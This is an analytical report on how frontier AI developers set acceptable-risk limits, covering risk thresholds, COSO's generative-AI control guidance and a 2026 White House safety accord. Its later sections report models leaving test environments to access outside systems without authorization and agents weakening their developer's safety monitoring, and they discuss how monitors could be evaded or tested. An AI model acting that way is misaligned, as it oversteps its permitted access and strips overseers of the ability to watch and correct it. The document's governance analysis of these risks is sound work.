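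Koessler and colleagues think the main advantage of risk thresholds is that they directly concern harm to society, whereas a capability threshold may restrict a harmless ability. A common unit, such as expected deaths, would also let a company treat biological and cyber risks consistently. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for managers to decide afterwards that whatever risk they found is acceptable, and gives them a reason to act on the estimate. A regulator that sets only the limit can also leave companies free to find better or cheaper safeguards.

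The main objection to risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate these risks well. Past incidents provide little data, and researchers don't fully understand how the models work or why they fail. The information needed is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence about who might attack. A fixed limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Another objection is that general-purpose AI, like electricity, has too many uses for its makers to answer for them all. Koessler and colleagues reply that regulators can specify which harms count. They concede that choosing the limit requires hard judgments about the value of lives and of future generations, but point out that companies already make these implicitly each time they release a model.

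"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" recommends that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. For now, risk estimates should inform decisions but not determine them. This is sensible advice for a company with good capability tests and poor risk estimates, but the poor estimates still affect its decisions because they are used to set the capability thresholds.

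### A worked example

In an invented example, a developer wants to release a model that is good at finding flaws in software. Its board will accept at most an added 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a major cyberattack. The company's analysts believe that 100 groups want to carry out such an attack and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success in a given year. The yearly chance that one of them succeeds is therefore about 100 × 1/100,000, or 1 in 1,000.

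The analysts estimate that the model would double each group's chance, raising the total to about 2 in 1,000. The added risk would be about 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the limit. The company then considers safeguards, such as filters that refuse dangerous requests and staff who look for suspicious accounts. If these stop 95 percent of the increase, the added risk falls to 1 in 20,000 and the company can release the model. If they stop only 80 percent, it falls to 1 in 5,000, which is still twice the limit.

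The company could use the same figures to set a capability threshold. Without safeguards, a model that raised each group's chance by a tenth would add about 1 in 10,000 to the risk, which is the amount the board allows. The analysts could look for the score on a hacking test that corresponds to that increase, and the company could require safeguards for any model that scores higher.

The result depends heavily on figures that the analysts largely guessed. Only the number of attackers and the strength of the safeguards vary in the table.

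| Groups of attackers | Share of the increase stopped | Added yearly risk | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 1 in 20,000 | Yes |
| 300 | 95% | About 1 in 6,700 | No |
| 100 | 80% | 1 in 5,000 | No |
| 40 | 80% | 1 in 12,500 | Yes |

Errors in the estimates also multiply. If the number of groups and each group's original chance of success could both be half or double the estimate, the added risk with the better safeguards could be anywhere from 1 in 80,000 to 1 in 5,000. Few people could say with confidence that 100 groups is a better guess than 40, so a manager with weak safeguards and a launch date could easily get under the limit by choosing the lower number. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each part of such an estimate to a different assessor, or having regulators check the result. Either would make the estimate harder to manipulate, but the number of attackers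 would still be unknown.

### What developers have published

Many developers promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish the thresholds at which they would consider severe risks intolerable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, 2025) scored the twelve resulting safety frameworks. It used 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, each scored from 0 to 100 percent. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

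Meta scored highest, at 22 percent, on setting a risk tolerance, which here means the maximum risk a company will accept. OpenAI scored 16 percent, xAI scored 13 percent, and the others scored below 10 percent. Several companies did better on one part of the assessment, describing in words the outcomes they want to prevent. Meta scored 75 percent on that part for listing catastrophic outcomes in each area, such as widespread economic damage from fraud. Google DeepMind scored 10 percent because it referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase.

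None of the twelve combined severity with probability. xAI gave a figure of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither said how likely such an event would have to be before the company would hold a model back. Rittenberg and Martens quote ordinary businesses that do attach probabilities to their possible losses, though those businesses usually have more past data to go on.

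Developers may also have a legal reason to be vague. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, so a precise promise is riskier to publish than a vague one.

The frameworks were also weak on the oversight structures that Schuett recommends. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero.

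The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, which Stelling and colleagues describe as aspirational. They assessed only what the frameworks promise, so a company with careful but undocumented practices would score badly, and one that ignored its promises could score well. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third. The absence of any stated probability is less open to dispute than the scores, because readers can check it in the documents. The findings describe 2025 and do not cover the new version of Anthropic's policy, released in February 2026.

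### Unsettled questions about acceptable risk

Even a company that wanted to state a probability would find little agreement on how to do it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists the definition of acceptable risk as one area where AI practice fits poorly with established risk management. Capability thresholds mostly show whether a harm is possible, and often leave out the outside conditions that make it more or less likely. They also work badly for harms that capability tests don't detect, such as violations of fundamental rights.

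The choice of baseline is another problem. Developers increasingly measure marginal risk, the difference their model makes compared with a baseline, but their baselines vary and include human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models. In the invented example, suppose a rival had already released a model that gave attackers 95 percent of the same help. Measured against that model, the new one would add only 1 in 20,000 to the risk, and its developer could release it without safeguards. If every developer reasoned this way, the total risk could keep rising. Stelling and colleagues found clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks that allow the companies to take competitors' practices into account in this way.

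Ziosi and colleagues also find that companies apply their thresholds unevenly. Some treat a threshold as a stopping point, and others as a trigger for a set of safeguards. Many leave no safety margin for errors in testing or for safeguards that fail, though the EU's Code of Practice requires one. In the example, the better safeguards leave the risk at half the limit, so the margin would disappear if there were twice as many attackers as the analysts thought.

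It is also unclear how to add up different risks. A developer might judge its model's risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons and fraud to be acceptable separately, without asking whether they are acceptable together. Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether one unacceptable risk should rule out a model whose other risks are all acceptable.

### Power's critique of risk appetite

The experience of banks is a warning against relying on a stated risk appetite. In *The risk management of nothing*, Power (2009) argues that an impoverished idea of risk appetite was part of the intellectual failure behind the financial crisis. He wants boards and regulators to see appetite as the result of a continuing organizational process that involves values as much as measurements. He also criticizes ERM for following "the logic of the audit trail" and for staying within the organization's boundaries, when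 the crisis came from connections between institutions. He concludes that, at worst, the security ERM provides is an illusion.

Rittenberg and Martens drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same crisis. They thought banks had set objectives without stating how much risk they would accept, and that a clear appetite for mortgage-backed investments would probably have led boards to ask what would happen if many mortgages failed at once. Both accounts could be partly true, since a bank could have no stated appetite for one risk and a meaningless one for another. But Rittenberg and Martens's claim about what boards would have asked is plausible but unproven. A board that trusted a model based on years of rising house prices could have approved a precise limit and still missed the danger.

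Koessler and colleagues avoid some of what Power objects to. They openly discuss the value judgments behind a threshold and don't want decisions to rest on a number alone. They also count harm to outsiders, which a company's risk appetite can leave out.

His point about boundaries is harder to answer. If ten developers each added a 1 in 20,000 risk by helping different groups of attackers, each would be within the invented limit, but together they would add 1 in 2,000. No single company's risk register would show that total. The audit trail is also a problem, because an internal auditor could confirm that the analysts in the example documented every step, used separate assessors and obtained the right signatures, even if their estimate of the number of attackers was wrong by a factor of ten.

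The word "appetite" may discourage questions. Marshall, Ojiako and Chipulu (2018), in *A futility perversity and jeopardy critique of risk appetite*, warn that once a metaphor dominates an organization, people tend to accept the reasoning that comes with it. Appetite ordinarily refers to what people want for themselves, but when a developer states its appetite for cyberattack risk, most of the people an attack would harm had no part in the decision.

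### Who should set the limit

COSO leaves the choice of risk appetite to the organization. Management develops the appetite, the board reviews and agrees to it, and both should consider shareholders' interests. Rittenberg and Martens say there is no "right" appetite and express no preference for a high or low one. They describe a company that ignored many health and safety rules because the fines cost less than compliance, and they criticize it for not understanding that the government might shut it down. This is a fair lesson in business risk, but it leaves out the workers, who bore the danger and presumably had a different appetite for it.

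Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies to set limits on harm to the public. A company receives most of the income from a release but bears only a small part of the harm from a disaster, so the limit that suits its shareholders will tend to be too loose for everyone else. Ziosi and colleagues note that in aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than airlines or manufacturers, decides how often catastrophic accidents are acceptable. A regulator's limit would also apply equally to competitors, so a cautious company would not lose business to one that chose a looser one.

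Regulators would find it hard to set risk thresholds, though. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged across industries and countries from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Regulators would need enough expertise to check companies' risk estimates, and perhaps to make their own. A national regulator also has authority over only some of the people affected, because a model released in one country can help an attacker in another.

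These difficulties are part of the case for companies to start setting risk thresholds now. A developer that releases a model has already accepted some level of risk, whether or not anyone has written it down. Writing it down would let outsiders object to the number and give companies and regulators practice in making estimates before much depends on them. The danger is that regulators could use a company's figure as the starting point for the official one.

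Koessler and colleagues suggest that "ideally regulators, but at least companies" should define the thresholds. They also describe an arrangement that would not require complete trust in the risk estimates, in which a company would have to notify its board or a regulator if a model's estimated risk passed the limit. The board or regulator could have the power to veto the release. Boards answer to shareholders, so giving the veto to a regulator instead would allow the public some say before the release.

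## COSO's AI guidance and the White House Accord of 2026

In the United States, the federal government has mostly left decisions about acceptable risk to AI developers. In September 2026 it persuaded six companies to promise internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, all familiar tools of corporate accounting. COSO had published guidance on internal control over AI that February, but for companies that use AI rather than build it. That guidance is about 30 pages long and describes controls in much more detail than the six companies' pledges, which fit on one page.

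### COSO's guidance for companies that use AI

In 2021 COSO published *Realize the Full Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, which applies its 2017 ERM framework to AI projects. If the manufacturer described earlier wanted software to choose its suppliers, the directors would ask whether this suited the company's plans and how much extra risk of fraud or delay they would accept. They would still need to decide what checks to put on the software once it was running.

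COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) is about those checks. Three professors of accounting and auditing wrote it with a managing director at the accounting firm EY and a finance director at Meta. The guidance is for managers who use AI, finance and compliance staff, IT security teams, boards, and internal and external auditors. Its definition of generative AI covers systems that create text, images or code, as well as AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks using other software.

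COSO kept the five components and 17 principles of its internal control framework and explained what each requires when generative AI does part of the work. Because generative AI can be "confidently wrong", staff should treat its outputs as claims that need evidence. An error that a clerk would make once can spread through thousands of records. A vendor's update can also change the system at short notice, and employees can start using generative AI without permission.

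Suppose the manufacturer uses AI to match invoices to purchase orders. The principle on responsibility requires a named person to own the tool and answer for its objectives, risks and controls. The principle on objectives requires managers to define what the tool is for, and COSO adds that they should first ask whether simpler, rule-based software would be more reliable. The principle on significant change calls for reassessing the risks before a vendor's new version affects any payments. The principle on technology controls calls for limiting who can alter the model's instructions and settings, and recording every change. The company should also run separate tests from time to time, because daily monitoring can miss a gradual loss of accuracy.

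The evidence the company must keep depends on how much it relies on the AI for financial reporting. If a manager approves accounting entries based only on the AI's matches, the company needs a record of the model version, the settings and the instructions it gave the model. It must also be able to explain how it chose samples for checking and dealt with exceptions. If an employee repeats the matching on a sample and documents the result, less evidence may be enough.

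COSO sorts uses of AI by what the system does rather than by product name, because product names change too often. Its eight types are extracting data, transforming data, processing transactions, carrying out multi-step tasks, making forecasts and judgments, monitoring for anomalies, retrieving and summarizing information, and working with people through a chat interface. They are listed roughly in the order that data moves toward a decision, which helps a company see where an error could start and what it would affect later.

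A six-step roadmap puts this into practice. The company sets up a governance committee, lists every use of AI (including unauthorized ones), assesses the risks, designs controls, introduces them and trains staff, and monitors the results. It then repeats the steps, since its models and uses will have changed.

### From a risk to the evidence an auditor would test

COSO's fourth type, autonomous task execution, comes closest to the agents that frontier developers build. One example is an agent that collects accounting records, reconciles them, assigns follow-up tasks and compiles the answers for review. COSO lists the risk that such an agent could break segregation of duties when it decides who does what. At the manufacturer, an agent that gives each task to whoever is free could assign the same employee to register a new supplier and to release that supplier's first payment.

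To reduce this risk, COSO recommends appointing a steward for the process and testing how the agent handles unusual cases. The company should simulate the effects of any change to the routing rules and have several people approve it before it goes live. Staff should be able to see why the agent sent a task to a particular person. Afterwards, the company should audit where tasks went and analyze cases where staff overrode the agent.

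These controls leave records, including a rulebook, simulation results, approvals and notices to users. An auditor could pick 20 rule changes from the system's log and check that each was simulated and approved before it took effect. The auditor could then trace a sample of payments to see whether the same person had registered the supplier and released the money. In COSO's terms, the rulebook alone would be enough to show that the control is present, and the samples would show whether it is functioning.

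In COSO's illustration, an internal audit department's agent sends work to a junior employee because someone mislabeled the staff's expertise, and the department responds by adding a second check for high-risk work. The cause is bad data, whereas in the manufacturer's case it would be a bad rule. COSO warns in its discussion of fraud that agents can create authorization problems and have "excessive agency", but its profile of autonomous task execution includes no test for an agent that gets around its restrictions to finish a task.

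COSO also does not address catastrophic harm or the development of frontier models. It discusses retraining and fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model) only as changes that a company using AI should control. In one example, a company retrains its expense-monitoring model when accuracy falls below a set level, then tests it against the old version before using it. These omissions are reasonable given the intended readers, since a company using a vendor's model could hardly test whether it would help someone build a biological weapon. But customers have limited insight into a vendor's training data, updates and controls, as COSO notes, so they have to trust the developer on those matters.

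COSO's suggestion that companies may need to redefine "control failure" would be harder to apply to developers. Generative AI's results vary, so COSO expects companies to rely increasingly on acceptable ranges for accuracy, bias, data leaks and other qualities instead of a single pass-or-fail measure. A range makes sense for software that misreads one invoice in 500, because the company can find and correct the mistake, but it is much less reassuring for a model that could break into a hospital's network.

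### What the six developers promised

President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) recounts safety failures that several signatories had disclosed in the preceding weeks. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organizations' systems without authorization. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments.

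Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, which signed the EU's Code of Practice, did not sign the Accord, while Meta signed only the Accord.

The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the commitments. Each company promises internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack systems or access them in unintended ways. An internal team must make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator must also assess them, and an independent board committee must oversee the whole arrangement.

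The signatories gave no dates in September but agreed on some at a later meeting with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the SEC. The White House published the dates on December 3 and listed SpaceX in place of xAI, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

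| Commitment | Nearest COSO component | Nearest role in the Three Lines Model | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Control activities | First line | Announce a roadmap by December 31, 2026; have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Monitoring | Second line, or third if it answers to the board | Form it by December 31, 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Monitoring, as a separate evaluation | Outside provider of assurance | Hire one by December 31, 2026 |
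| Independent board committee | Control environment | Governing body | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 |

"Monitoring" has two meanings here. Under the first commitment, developers monitor their models, which COSO would classify as a control activity. COSO uses the word to mean checking that the controls themselves still work, which is the task of the internal team and the external auditor.

Two parts of COSO's framework have no clear equivalent among the commitments. The signatories named several kinds of threat but did not promise to assess how likely or severe the harm might be, or to withhold a model if its risk exceeded some level. They also did not promise to publish the auditors' findings. A developer could therefore keep all four promises and still fail COSO's test of effectiveness, which requires every component to be present and functioning.

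Whether the internal team would amount to internal audit depends on whom it answers to, which the wording leaves unclear. The companies agreed to "empower" the team but used the word "independent" only for the external auditor and the board committee. The committee is to receive reports from "the internal and external auditors and evaluators", which probably includes the team. But it will also receive reports from the people who operate the controls, who are part of management. Sending reports to the board would not by itself meet the IIA's conditions for internal audit. The team must also see that problems get fixed, which internal auditors normally leave to managers so that the auditors can judge the result. On the December list, the team's task is simply to "monitor model safety", which sounds more like second-line work. A company could apparently place the team under an executive and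 still keep its promise, as long as the committee received the team's reports.

### Criteria, qualifications and independence

In a Sarbanes–Oxley attestation, the auditor usually assesses controls against COSO's framework. Under the Accord, the auditor checks whether controls are "operating as intended", and the developer decides what is intended. If a developer set its monitoring software to review one in ten of an agent's actions, an auditor could truthfully report that the software was operating as intended, even if the agent did something dangerous in the other nine. By COSO's standard, the auditor would also assess whether the controls together reduce risk to an acceptable level, although the company would still define "acceptable".

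Better criteria may follow. Mascellino reports that the signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Their minimum internal standards are due at the end of January, but they are supposed to hire their auditors a month earlier, so some auditors could sign a contract before anyone has settled what they should test. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

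The promise that models will not hack other systems is more definite, because an auditor can look for incidents. It also goes further than COSO, which holds that controls can give only reasonable assurance. A developer that went a year without an incident might have good controls, poor detection or good luck, and the auditor would need to work out which.

Financial audit also has rules about who may do the work. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to register and inspect the firms that audit public companies. The act bars these firms from designing financial information systems for a company they are auditing. It also puts the audit committee of the company's board, rather than management, in charge of hiring the auditor.

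The Accord's signatories adopted no such rules, and Desai (2026) criticizes this omission in *Schellman CEO*. She describes an evaluator that accepts a narrow assignment, tests what it was hired to test and issues a favorable report. Customers might take the report as an endorsement of the whole system, even if the evaluator had helped design the controls. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, transparent methods and independent reviews of the auditors' work.

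Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so her company would probably gain from the standards she recommends. Her account of the gap is easy to confirm from the commitments. Her remedy is less certain to work, because accreditation can show that a firm follows sound procedures without showing that it could find a dangerous ability in a new model. She accepts that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system, and she warns against making assurance too expensive for smaller developers.

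The American Institute of CPAs, one of COSO's sponsors, now has a joint service with AIUC, which certifies AI agents. The service combines SOC 2, a standard examination of a company's controls, with technical tests of AI agents that assessors repeat every quarter. Quarterly testing is much closer to the pace of frontier releases than a yearly audit.

Rules on qualifications and independence would not guarantee good audits. Financial auditors work under such rules, and the restatement cases cited by GAO showed that they still often miss weak controls. AI auditors would start with fewer rules and much less experience, and their clients would know far more about the technology than they do.

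### The dispute over voluntary pledges

Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce the commitments. Trump called them "morally binding" and praised the developers' "self-policing". He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with people who misuse AI. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against deceptive claims by companies and so might have had a role if a developer falsely said it was keeping its commitments.

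The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that voluntary commitments need binding enforcement or federal oversight. Duball also quotes Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who sees legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers as the only way to reduce the harm. He thinks the public suffers the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions. If so, an audit that only the developer reads would do little to change its incentives. Developers do face some legal risk, however. OpenAI is already facing a class action over a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

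Defenders see the commitments as a first step. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said they were "a start" and not everything the companies would ever do. The signatories also accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls the agreement "in many ways a positive step" but says it leaves questions about frontier AI unanswered. At the launch, the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

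Speed is probably the best argument for the pledges. Congress is at an impasse over AI, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had made an earlier House report's proposals obsolete. The signatories, by contrast, agreed to hire auditors about three months after signing. But the pledges could stay voluntary for a long time, as COSO's own framework did before the Sarbanes–Oxley Act.

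Trump also argued that the complexity of AI models makes them very hard for outsiders to examine. That would hinder the external auditors on whom the Accord depends as much as it would hinder a regulator. By contrast, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that developers can work under constraints that outsiders can verify and independently audit. If they are right, complexity is a weaker reason to keep regulators out.

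The board committee could help even without enforcement. According to Duball, the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the breach at Hugging Face. Under the Accord, the teams that run the controls will report to a committee of independent directors, so executives will no longer be the only people who hear such warnings. The directors would still have to understand the warnings and be willing to delay a release.

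### Monitoring a system that can interfere

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its AI agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. COSO's monitoring component is designed largely for things that may be faulty or change gradually, but that do not interfere with the monitoring itself.

COSO expects interference from people, so it worries about collusion and managers who override controls. But its 2026 guidance recommends handling AI models like other IT assets, with access limits and approvals for changes. It also says that AI systems used for monitoring "themselves need monitoring", but the reason it gives is that their detection rules may become inaccurate or out of date.

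Some of COSO's controls could still help if a developer treated its agents more like employees. COSO recommends that two people approve any change to the rules an AI monitoring system uses to detect problems. A developer could extend this by denying agents access to the software that monitors them and to the logs auditors would later read. This would be harder at a company whose agents write and maintain much of its software, because the monitoring system is software too.

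COSO also suggests using AI to check AI by comparing the outputs of independent models. A developer might use one of its models to monitor another, but the two may have been trained on similar data with similar methods, and so could share blind spots. An auditor would have to test whether the second model detects the first one's misbehavior, for example by planting known violations and counting how many it reports.
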